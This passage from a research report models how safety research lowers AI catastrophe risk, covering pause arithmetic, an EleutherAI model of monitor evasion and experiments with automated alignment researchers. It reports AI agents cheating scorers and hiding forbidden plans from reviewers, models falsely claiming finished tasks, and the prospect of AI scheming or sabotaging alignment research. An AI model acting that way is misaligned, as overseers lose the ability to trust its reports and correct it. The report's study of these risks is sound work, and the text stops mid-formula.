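| Affordable delay | 12 months | Judgment of the AI Futures Project |
| Form of the safety-case regime | A 12-month pause at the start | Gan's modelling choice |
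| Compute growth and shares | Doubles every 6 months; 45, 50 and 5 percent | Assumed |
| Learning multiplier | Half needs no compute; square root for the rest | Assumed |
| Shape of the hazard | Three quarters of it late; half of it state hazard | Assumed |
| Safety yield | 8.3 percent of later hazard a month | Solved from the rows above |

The pause affects the estimated yield more than any other choice Gan made himself. If he had represented the same regime as a six-month pause, the equation would give a yield of about 16 percent a month, because the lab would have to learn as much in half the time. If he had kept the 12 months but moved the idle research compute into safety, learning would run 2.16 times as fast, and a yield of about 4 percent a month would be enough. This second version is arguably more realistic, since companies under such a regime would have a strong reason to put more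 effort into safety. The AI Futures Project's two probabilities give no reason to prefer any of the three versions, so they are compatible with a fourfold range of yields. Placing the pause late in the takeoff period would also raise the yield needed to reach 40 percent, because the lab would be waiting with a more dangerous model and the new knowledge would have less hazard left to reduce.

Some other inputs hardly affect the fitted yield, which is 8.1 percent with a takeoff period of 36 months instead of 18. The probability at full speed does not affect it either, provided that the regime cuts the cumulative hazard in the same proportion. Gan reruns the scenario with probabilities of 25, 10 and 5 percent at full speed, and in the 25 percent case the same proportional cut brings the risk down to 10 percent. Samotsvety and surveyed AI researchers gave much lower estimates of the probability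 at full speed, but they never said how much a safety-case regime would help. Gan applies the AI Futures Project's answer to their estimates, so the reruns are no evidence that these forecasters would agree on the productivity of safety research.

### Two ways of making research less productive

Gan uses two methods to calculate what would happen if safety research were half as productive as the fitted rate implies. The methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy.

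In the first, he keeps the hazards h and k as they are, so the models are as dangerous as before, but the lab learns less about how to protect people from them. The probability of catastrophe at full speed then rises from 75 percent to 93.5 percent, or to 99.6 percent if research produces nothing at all.

In the second convention, Gan rescales h and k so that the probability at full speed stays at 75 percent. This makes sense for someone who trusts the 75 percent but not the way the model divides it up. That figure already includes whatever protection the lab builds along the way, so if the protection is weaker than Gan supposed but the total risk is the same, the unprotected models must be less dangerous than he supposed. At zero productivity, the final model's state hazard is 0.60 a month under this convention and 2.82 under the other.

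Gan's simulations of a risk ceiling show the difference. The ceiling limits the combined hazard rate of all companies to 0.0492 a month. When the hazard reaches this limit, the lab slows down just enough to stay under it and moves the freed compute into safety research.

| Safety productivity | Hazards fixed: full speed | Hazards fixed: with ceiling | Risk held at 75 percent: full speed | Risk held at 75 percent: with ceiling |
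|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 75.0 | 64.5 | 75.0 | 64.5 |
| One half | 93.5 | 88.1 | 75.0 | 81.6 |
| One quarter | 97.9 | 98.6 | 75.0 | 95.1 |

(Probabilities of catastrophe, in percent.)

At half the fitted productivity, the ceiling lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points if the hazards are fixed and raises it by almost 7 if the full-speed risk is held at 75 percent. The ceiling can raise the risk because a lab that learns slowly spends years just below it, and a low hazard over many months can add up to more risk than a high hazard over a few. With fixed hazards, full speed is so dangerous that spending years just below the ceiling is still less risky.

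The first convention is used to estimate how much worse off the world is if the same models meet weaker safety work. It suits someone who has independent evidence of how dangerous unprotected models are. The second is used to test whether a policy still helps when people already believe in a certain overall risk but safety research turns out to account for less of the protection. Gan uses fixed hazards to work out which promises a regulator can keep, and mostly holds the risk at 75 percent to compare policies. Results from the two sets of calculations can't simply be combined, and a statement such as "the ceiling backfires when research is weak" is incomplete unless it specifies the convention used.

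### What protection is worth and who pays for it

Gan measures the input to safety research in months and shares of compute, while economists more often use money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that US policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, society could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year to prevent it, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment".

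That condition is the unknown rate of research improvement in different units. The $100,000 is the value per person of removing the whole 1 percent risk. If twenty years of spending removed half the risk, the benefit would be $50,000 a person, and if it removed none, the money would be wasted. A fuller model by Jones, a Stanford economist, justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year for most of the scenarios and parameters he considered, even if future generations count for nothing. Klement, in *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investor's summary of the paper, reports that in one case the best level of spending is still 5.9 percent of GDP if the measures reduce the risk by 20 percent instead of by half.

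High spending on safety research can be justified even if its effectiveness is in doubt, because the stakes are so large compared with the cost. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not name the exact amount to spend. A regulator's guarantee that the hazard will stay below some level is a stricter requirement than Jones's, because it has to hold even in the bad case. His cost-benefit calculation can average over good and bad cases, so an even chance that the spending is useless halves the expected benefit and may still leave the spending worthwhile.

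Chips that a lab uses for safety research are unavailable for other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, examines whether that compute should come from customers or from capability research. It starts from the same 50, 5 and 45 percent split. If the compute comes from customers, they get less service now and the frontier advances on schedule. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share for now, but the frontier advances more slowly. Customers still lose something in that case, because the lab takes longer to finish development and turn its research compute over to them.

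The choice therefore depends on how much of the compute customers will receive after development is complete. Above a certain share, called the funding threshold, a delay would deprive customers of so much compute that taking the extra safety compute from them does less harm than taking it from capability research. Below it, capability research should also contribute. Another option in the paper is front-loading, which means spending more of the safety compute early, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. In Gan's learning formula, a 10 percent share of compute adds as much knowledge in month 1 as in month 18 but uses only about an eighth as many chips, and the results of early research protect every later model. If learning instead depends on the number of chips or the quality of the models, much of this advantage disappears.

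### Protection that has to keep pace with AI

In Gan's main version, knowledge never wears out. A 2026 model from EleutherAI, an AI research group, instead assumes that each new generation of AI brings new ways to fail, so safety researchers have to keep adding protection to maintain the same coverage. David Johnston developed the model with a lot of help from AI systems and describes it as less rigorous than typical academic work.

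This model divides the AI work that goes into building the next generation of AI into two kinds. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct later systems. Uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee and tends to make their work uncooperative too. The model tracks the uncooperative share and includes no hazard rate or catastrophe. The share starts at 5 percent, based on audits and monitoring at AI companies that point to observed misbehaviour of about 2.5 percent, and on a rough assumption that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour.

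Several rates determine what happens next:

- Leakage is the fraction of well-intentioned work that accidentally produces uncooperative systems. The central value is 6.2 percent, for people and AI alike.
- Self-propagation is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. The central value is 1, which means equally well.
- Observability is the fraction of misbehaviour that existing monitoring covers. It starts at 50 percent and falls if uncooperative AI gets better at evasion or if systems become harder to understand.
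- The fix rate is how fast developers correct the problems they have found. Scores for known misbehaviour in five of Anthropic's recent model reports fell by half about every four months.

Developers have fixed 28 percent of all current misbehaviour at the central values, because they observe half of it and have fixed 56 percent of what they observe. The uncooperative share of newly built AI labour is then

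share of new production = 0.72 × (leakage + self-propagation) / total production

Today human developers contribute about five times as much as AI does. Their leakage and the existing uncooperative work together make up about 5 percent of new production, so the uncooperative share is stable. If AI did nearly all of the work, with the same leakage and fix rate, human labour would no longer dilute the 5 percent of AI that is uncooperative, and its share of new production would rise to about 8 percent. As that share grows, uncooperative AI reproduces more of itself and puts more effort into evading monitors, which lowers observability. On the central path, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25 percent.

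EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. To test how robust the result is, it ran the model many times with seven of the rates drawn at random from broad ranges. The share stayed below 10 percent in 35 percent of the runs. If self-propagation and leakage also fluctuate over time, that figure falls to between 20 and 29 percent, because bad periods can do lasting damage while good ones add little safety. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and, like Gan's, are not forecasts.

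The group also published an interactive map of outcomes, which varies one or two rates at a time, keeps the others at their central values, and shows where each combination leads. Any one of these changes brings the long-run share below 10 percent:

| What changes | How much it has to change |
|---|---|
| Leakage from AI work | Falls by about half |
| Self-propagation of uncooperative work | Falls by about 30 percent |
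| Monitoring | Roughly triples |
| Fix rate | Rises about sixfold |

Tripling monitoring does as much as raising the fix rate sixfold, because developers can only fix what they have found. Even an extremely high fix rate leaves the uncooperative share at about 8 percent. If the share starts lower, or if human developers make fewer mistakes, it still eventually settles at 25 percent, because AI ends up doing almost all the work.

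The weakest assumption may be that all observed misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that most of it doesn't today and expects this to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the long-run share is about 1.5 percent instead of 25, a larger difference than any entry in the table would make. At the measured fix rate, known misbehaviour in those reports halves every four months, twice as fast as the hazard in Gan's scenario at the usual safety share. But this rate comes from tests for problems that developers already know about, so it is weak evidence about the problems they have missed. Nobody knows how to convert it into a chance of catastrophe.

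The two models also differ in the effect of time. In the main version of Gan's model, a lab that continues its safety research for an extra year has more protection at every later stage. EleutherAI measures progress by the growth of AI labour rather than by calendar time. Monitoring, evasion and new failures all grow along with that labour, so a takeoff that lasts twice as long follows the same path to the same uncooperative share. A slowdown changes the outcome only if developers use it to do more monitoring and fixing for each unit of growth in AI labour.

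## How fast safety research improves and whether AI speeds it up

Gan's rate of 8.3 percent a month rests on judgments that data on safety research could in principle replace, but most of the data measure only how much research people do or how well models score on safety tests. In 2026, researchers also began testing how much safety research AI can do itself. This may be the largest uncertainty in the rate, because a good automated researcher could multiply safety productivity within a few months, while a bad one could lead a lab to believe it has protection that it lacks.

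### Counting effort

Counting safety researchers, papers or funding requires a definition of safety research, and people disagree about what it should be. The LessWrong essay's highest estimate of past alignment work was more than seven times its lowest. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes several reasons why the label is unreliable. People tend to accept anything by a well-known safety team as safety research. Companies present capability gains as safety gains to improve their image, and researchers describe ordinary projects in terms of safety to attract grants. Totals of papers or funding include all of this work.

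Better records would solve part of the problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how many researchers they have, how much they spend on compute and how they divide compute among research activities. Most of this data would be fairly easy to collect, but it would not measure what the research achieved. A lab that doubles its safety staff may double its protection, or the new staff may only duplicate existing work.

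AI also weakens the link between headcount and effort. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment, discussed below, in which human researchers earned $150 an hour and an AI agent cost about $4 an hour to run. At those rates, $1,200 would pay for 8 hours of one person's work or about 300 hours of an agent's, excluding the cost of the chips on which the agent trained its models. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods and wrote a short paper about each one, so counting papers would overstate the field's progress.

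Counts of results have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. That shows more activity, but most such commitments are voluntary, and we cannot tell from the count whether any of them reduced the danger.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Test scores come closer to measuring protection. A model that gives fewer harmful answers than its predecessor seems safer, and researchers use safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) to measure the improvement. Ren and colleagues examined whether the scores measure anything different from general capability.

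They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. To give each model a single capability score, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scoring every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100 percent means that both scores rank the models in the same order, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

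| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising strong models | 88.8 percent |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 percent |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 percent |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7 percent |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2 percent |
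| GCG | Refusing harmful requests that carry a machine-made suffix | −28.4 percent |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9 percent |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8 percent |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 percent |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the first four rows of the table are as closely related to capability as the capability benchmarks are to one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track capability.

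The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 20.1 percent when measured by root mean squared calibration error, a common formula, but 95.5 percent when measured by the Brier score. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model gets more questions right. A company could therefore report better "calibration" just by training a more accurate model.

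In Gan's model, a safety gain that comes with capability belongs in the hazard of an unprotected model, and safety knowledge should include only what researchers add beyond that. Treating a rise in TruthfulQA scores as safety knowledge credits researchers with an improvement that larger models bring anyway. With sycophancy, a modeller could make the opposite mistake and give researchers too little credit. If safety scores stay flat while capability rises, researchers may have achieved a lot, because the scores would probably have fallen without their work. A modeller needs the difference between a model's safety score and the score expected at its level of capability.

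The correlations are out of date. The most capable models in the 2024 study included Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, and Ren and colleagues recommended repeating the measurements as training methods change. A correlation across 26 models also can't separate the effect of capability from that of safety training, since the developers with the most compute may also have done the most safety work. And a low correlation shows only that a test measures something other than capability, which may not matter for preventing a catastrophe.

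Later measurements avoid some of these problems by following known failures over time or by testing the same model before and after a change. EleutherAI used the first method to measure the fall in known misbehaviour in Anthropic's model reports, but each new model was also more capable. Chen and colleagues used the second method, which isolates the effect of a safety technique much better.

Estimating a hazard rate from even an accurate benchmark measurement requires assuming how much of the danger the benchmarks cover. Suppose that 30 percent of the danger comes from failures that benchmarks cover, and that researchers eliminate 90 percent of those failures. Measured failures fall tenfold, but the hazard falls by only 27 percent. Perfect scores would lower it by 30 percent. If the benchmarks covered 90 percent of the danger, the same research would lower the hazard by 81 percent. Nobody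 knows the real share, and it may change as models become able to do harm in new ways.

### The part of research that AI does not speed up

Suppose that AI does a share p of the work k times as fast as people do, and that the rest takes as long as before. The total time falls from 1 to (1 − p) + p/k, so research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose, as an illustration, that AI makes 70 percent of safety work and 95 percent of capability work ten times as fast. Safety research then takes 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37 of its former time, so it goes 2.7 times as fast. Capability research takes 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 of its former time, so it goes 6.9 times as fast. In the earlier example of two dates, these speed-ups would reduce the chance that safety comes first from 25 percent to about 12 percent.

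The work that AI doesn't do soon becomes the bottleneck. Even if AI did 70 percent of safety work instantly, safety research as a whole would go only 3.3 times as fast. If AI instead did 80 percent of the work at ten times the speed, the whole would go 3.6 times as fast. An estimate of how fast AI works is therefore of limited use without an estimate of how much of the work it can do.

A scenario also has to specify when the speed-up begins. If safety research in Gan's scenario went 2.7 times as fast from the first month of the takeoff period, the lab's knowledge would divide the final hazard by about 66 instead of 4.7. In Gan's variant, where the yield triples as models improve, the gain arrives so late that the hazard is divided by only about 8. Even if two modellers both assume that AI will roughly triple the pace of safety research, their estimates of the final hazard can therefore differ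 by a factor of about eight.

The formula also leaves out the order in which people have to do the work. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes research that people can do in parallel from research they must do in sequence. A hundred teams can each test a different training method, but they can't work on the fifth step of a theory until somebody has finished the fourth. If a project would take one team ten years, and four of those years consist of steps that depend on one another while the other six can be split among teams, a hundred teams would finish it in 4 + 6/100, or 4.06 years, and a thousand teams would finish only about three weeks sooner.

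AI can provide more researchers, by running many copies of a model, and faster ones. Extra copies help only with work that can be done in parallel. Faster researchers can also shorten work that must be done in sequence, unless a step has to wait for a long experiment or for a stronger model to be built. Soares worries that capability research is easier to do in parallel than alignment research. If he is right, a large increase in effort on both would bring advanced AI closer, while the decisive alignment work would still take years.

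### Which field gains more

The best reason to expect AI to speed up capability research more than safety research is that capability research gets faster and clearer feedback. An agent that changes a training method can often test the result on a benchmark within hours and try again. Alignment researchers need to know whether a powerful model would act against people if it had the opportunity, and nobody can safely give it the opportunity just to find out. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems may hide their misbehaviour, which makes it harder to tell whether safety is improving. AI also has more published papers and code to learn from in capability research, and companies have a stronger commercial reason to automate it. A misaligned AI might deliberately do poor alignment research while working normally on capabilities.

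Other considerations favour safety research. A shortage of chips limits much capability research, especially experiments with new ways to train large models from scratch, so extra labour achieves less there. Alignment theory needs hardly any chips, and many useful safety experiments are short. To test whether a monitor catches an AI that plants a flaw in code, researchers need many attempts, but these can be mediocre. Capability researchers may also lose part of their advantage, because directly testing a model on tasks that last weeks takes weeks.

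These arguments suggest that AI would speed up some parts of safety research more than others. Building monitors and testing models for dangerous abilities involve a lot of engineering and look relatively easy to speed up. Theory needs few chips but is the hardest to speed up, because it depends on new ideas and there are few ways to check them. A single speed-up estimate for all safety research averages over these differences, so it would be far too optimistic if the work still needed turns out to be theoretical.

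Speeding up safety and capabilities research equally would not let safety catch up if it is behind. Suppose that at today's pace safety research needs another six years and dangerous AI is four years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, safety needs about seven months and dangerous AI is about five months away. Developers could change the order by assigning more of their automated researchers to safety. But several companies would probably have such researchers at about the same time, and most of them would have to do this while their rivals were tempted not to.

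Measurements could settle part of this. Chan and colleagues write that it is unclear whether AI raises safety teams' productivity as much as other teams'. They suggest that companies regularly survey their staff and compare the answers by team, and that evaluators test AI on safety tasks as well as capability tasks. A randomised trial comparing people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks would be more expensive. Staff surveys would be the cheapest way to replace the illustrative 70 and 95 percent above with estimates based on evidence, although people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

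### Research with a clear score

Chen and colleagues tested automated safety research where success is easy to measure. They chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy, invasion of privacy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to correct it in a small open model. The agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, read a shared survey of earlier research and could build on one another's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

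A separate program scored the trained models on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these results so that a method with no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. The program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents also could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. These rules make it hard to attribute an improvement in the score to a gain in capability.

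For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and for almost every failure they also appeared in open-ended conversations run by an automated auditor. When agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

The methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. In two separate runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap. The agents treated one known failure in a small model, so the second figure is not 29 percent of all hazard. Converting it into Gan's units as if it were would equate two days of automated work with four months of research at his fitted rate. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

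The comparison with people is weaker than it first appears. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and because the scores are noisy, the best one is partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the capability check, so any agent method that did both would win. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

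A further trial came closer to the situation that matters for the takeoff period, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised for this same audit, and Anthropic's own training had to address far more than ten failures.

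A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI that optimised more strongly for its score could cheat in more serious ways, for example by tampering with the scoring.

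For a scenario model, these results support a large speed-up in the part of safety research that has reliable tests. They do not show how large that part is, and it may shrink. With 30-minute training runs, researchers can test almost a hundred methods on one chip in two days, but they can test only one if a failure appears only after an agent has worked for two days. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability.

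### Research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave a similar agent a harder kind of task. It had to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the "personas" that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. Because the papers were not public, the agent could not look up the answers. Each run used Claude Opus 4.8 and lasted six days, with $3,000 for running the model and more for chips. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

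They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and had produced complete manuscripts. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable. But when those hypotheses ran into difficulty, the agents dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets and settled for narrower claims. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the study. The agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

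Another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the same mistakes when one task was repeated with it, although that agent spent all its money in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. If anything, the agents were too ready to abandon an exciting claim for a negative finding.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the manuscripts, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them stricter. The human authors had worked for months, compared with six days for the AI. Some of the team were known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, a possible bias that they disclose. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model. A better agent might do well on the same task within a year, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI will do during a takeoff.

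Both experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, and the difference in results fits the argument about feedback. The agents kept improving when a program scored every attempt, but they worked hard on weak ideas when they had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer. In the bottleneck formula, this means a high speed-up for engineering and, at present, little or none for choosing and redesigning the research. But capability research needs judgment too, and only one of the two papers concerned anything close to alignment. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is a reason to lower the estimated speed-up for open-ended work in both safety and capability research, but it doesn't show which field has more of that work.

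### Errors that pass review

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step estimate of AI risk appeared earlier, argues that alignment research can be automated safely. He distinguishes three kinds of research: work that raises a measurable score, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work, which people can judge by little except argument. In his account, AI can start with the kinds that people can check. The results, such as better tools for examining models and a better understanding of how training generalises, can then help people evaluate the conceptual work. He recognises that an AI with hidden goals could sabotage the process.

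Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that such a plan can fail even if no AI sabotages anything. In the plan they consider, which is similar to Carlsmith's, each generation of AI helps research the safety of the next. People and AI together estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the model, which then helps assess its successor.

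Their argument starts with why that estimate is hard to make. Researchers cannot directly observe whether a powerful model would turn against people, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about that risk. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgment a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because it has no clear criterion of success and people make systematic errors when judging it.

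Researchers have to combine many results that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that, before any research, the probability of scheming is 50 percent, and that ten papers each double the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose nobody has found a mistake in any of the papers, but there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and are worthless. The probability of scheming is then about 5 percent, fifty times as high.

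People doing the research alone would face these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with AI, for several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI makes mistakes that people would not make and so do not look for. An agent might, for instance, give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.
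- Copies of one model share their training and therefore their blind spots.
- AI can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and cannot trace how the results depend on one another.
- Some solutions may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

Current models already show milder forms of this. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. People can still catch most such errors fairly easily.

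In other sciences, later experiments tend to expose mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but they eventually gave up the idea after experiments contradicted it. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an overconfident safety assessment this way, because the experiment that exposes it could be the deployment of a misaligned AI. AI agents would therefore have to get the hard judgments right the first time, and training them on human ratings will not teach them to do so if the ratings are unreliable.

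That leaves two candidate methods. The first is to train AI on related tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and rely on the skill generalising to the real task. But developers cannot confirm that it has generalised without a way to grade the real task. The second is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgment into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AIs argue and a person judges a single disputed point. Some of the smaller questions may still need expert judgment, and existing methods do not address how to combine results that could all be wrong together.

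Bowkis and colleagues describe what could go wrong, but they do not estimate how often serious errors would survive review. They also give less attention to the advantages of automated research. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave detailed logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that a company can monitor an agent continuously, which no employee would tolerate.

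Gan's model cannot represent undetected error, because it assumes the lab always knows its own hazard rate. A scenario that includes automated research needs to track both the lab's actual safety knowledge and the knowledge it believes it has. Suppose a lab thinks its research has halved the hazard three times, but two of those halvings didn't happen because the research behind them shared a mistake. The real hazard is four times what the lab believes, and the lab will speed up when it should slow down. Faster research makes this worse if it adds to believed knowledge more quickly than to actual knowledge.

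### The last problem left to people

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer calls completely automated alignment research a contradiction in terms. Once people start a process in which AI improves itself, with an automated alignment researcher attached and no further human involvement, he argues, the combined system is either aligned with humanity or not. Building that system is the last alignment work people do, and they cannot delegate it to AI because the quality of everything that follows depends on it.

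Conitzer allows one possible exception, an AI that could simulate human beings faithfully and so keep consulting them. Nobody can do this today. A less faithful simulation would rely on a learned model of what people want, which brings back the original problem of whether an AI has learned that correctly. He also doesn't think keeping people nominally in charge would be enough, because the process may move too fast for them, or the AI may understand the world in ways they cannot follow. He compares this to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey.

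He does not object to help from capable AI, and thinks some automated alignment would be better than none if companies go ahead anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". His argument does not show that people would fail at the last piece of work, and a supporter of Carlsmith's approach could answer that AI will have helped people prepare for it.

If Conitzer is right, full automation requires a different kind of scenario model. As long as people can check and correct the research, protection can build up gradually, and AI can speed this up. After a complete handover, people can no longer add to that protection themselves. The modeller then has to estimate how likely the system was to be aligned at the time of the handover, however fast automated research proceeds afterwards.

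## What extra time buys at different rates of progress

A pause or slowdown in AI development gives safety researchers more time before models become more dangerous. It also gives existing models more time to cause a catastrophe. Which effect is larger depends on how much the researchers learn, how well their results carry over to stronger models, and when the extra time comes.

### The value of a month

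Gan compares a lab that never stops with one that pauses, continues its safety research, and then follows the same path at the same pace. For a short pause, the cumulative hazard saved per month is

v = mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge that a month of research adds, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard rate while the lab stands still. New knowledge lowers all later hazard by the same proportion, so it is worth more when more hazard lies ahead. During the pause, w is state hazard alone, since nobody is training a stronger model.

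At the start of the takeoff period in Gan's scenario, m is 0.0861, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. The first month of a pause therefore removes 0.119 of hazard and adds 0.002, for a net reduction of about 0.117. Later months remove less because earlier ones have already removed part of the hazard. A full year reduces the hazard by 0.875, about seven and a half times the first month's net reduction.

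The benefit of that first month is about fifty times its downside. If the 75 percent risk at full speed is right, an early pause's benefit would still equal its downside if research were only one fiftieth as productive as in Gan's fit. The margin is this wide because he assumes that the first model of the takeoff period is hardly dangerous.

A pause loses value as development goes on, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. At the usual rate of learning, pausing starts to raise the risk after month 15.9 of 18. If the lab moves its idle research compute into safety, it learns about twice as fast and can usefully pause until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns half as fast as usual and can usefully pause only until month 14.8. Learning more than four times as fast therefore moves the last useful date by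 less than two months, so near the end of this scenario, better safety research can hardly make up for starting a pause late.

### The same pause at four rates

Gan's equation for a year's pause at the start of the takeoff period can also be solved for other rates of safety research. Suppose the risk at full speed stays at 75 percent and compute stands still during the pause. If research is a times as productive as in Gan's fit, the cumulative hazard is

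H = 0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12aσ)) / (aσ) + 1.386 × e^(−12aσ)

with σ = 0.0861. At twice the fitted productivity, the lab gains 0.172 units of knowledge a month, or 2.07 in a year. That multiplies the later hazard by e^(−2.07), or 0.127, and reduces it from 1.386 to 0.175. Waiting adds 0.012, so H is 0.187 and the probability of catastrophe is about 17 percent. Gan gives the result for the fitted rate, and the other rows below apply the same arithmetic to different rates.

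| Safety productivity | Hazard from waiting | Hazard after the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the fitted rate | 0.012 | 0.175 | 17 percent |
| Fitted rate | 0.018 | 0.493 | 40 percent |
| Half the fitted rate | 0.022 | 0.827 | 57 percent |
| Zero | 0.028 | 1.386 | 76 percent |

Suppose that productivity is equally likely to be double the fitted rate or zero. Its average is the fitted rate, but the average risk is about 46 percent, compared with 40 percent at the fitted rate. Doubling the rate lowers the risk by 23 percentage points, while a rate of zero raises it by 36. A planner who puts the average rate into the equation will therefore overestimate how much the pause reduces risk, as happened with average rates in the two-date model.

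The pause is still a good bet in this example. It raises the risk by 0.7 points if research is useless and lowers it by 58 points if research is twice as productive as in the fit. On these numbers, a chance of just over 1 percent of the higher rate would justify the pause. The numbers leave out rivals, lost services and the ways a pause can go wrong.

### Waiting for a single launch

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) applies the same reasoning to the simpler decision of when to launch a superintelligent system. The launch carries a one-off risk, which falls as safety research advances. Until the launch, humanity faces a yearly background risk of extinction from other causes. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that year's safety work reduces the launch risk by more than the year's background risk.

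In Binder's example, the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Once the launch risk is down to about 1 percent, another year removes only about 0.1 percentage points, which is no more than the background risk, so it is time to launch. If k is the rate at which the launch risk falls and b is the background risk, and a successful launch ends the background risk, the highest acceptable launch risk is

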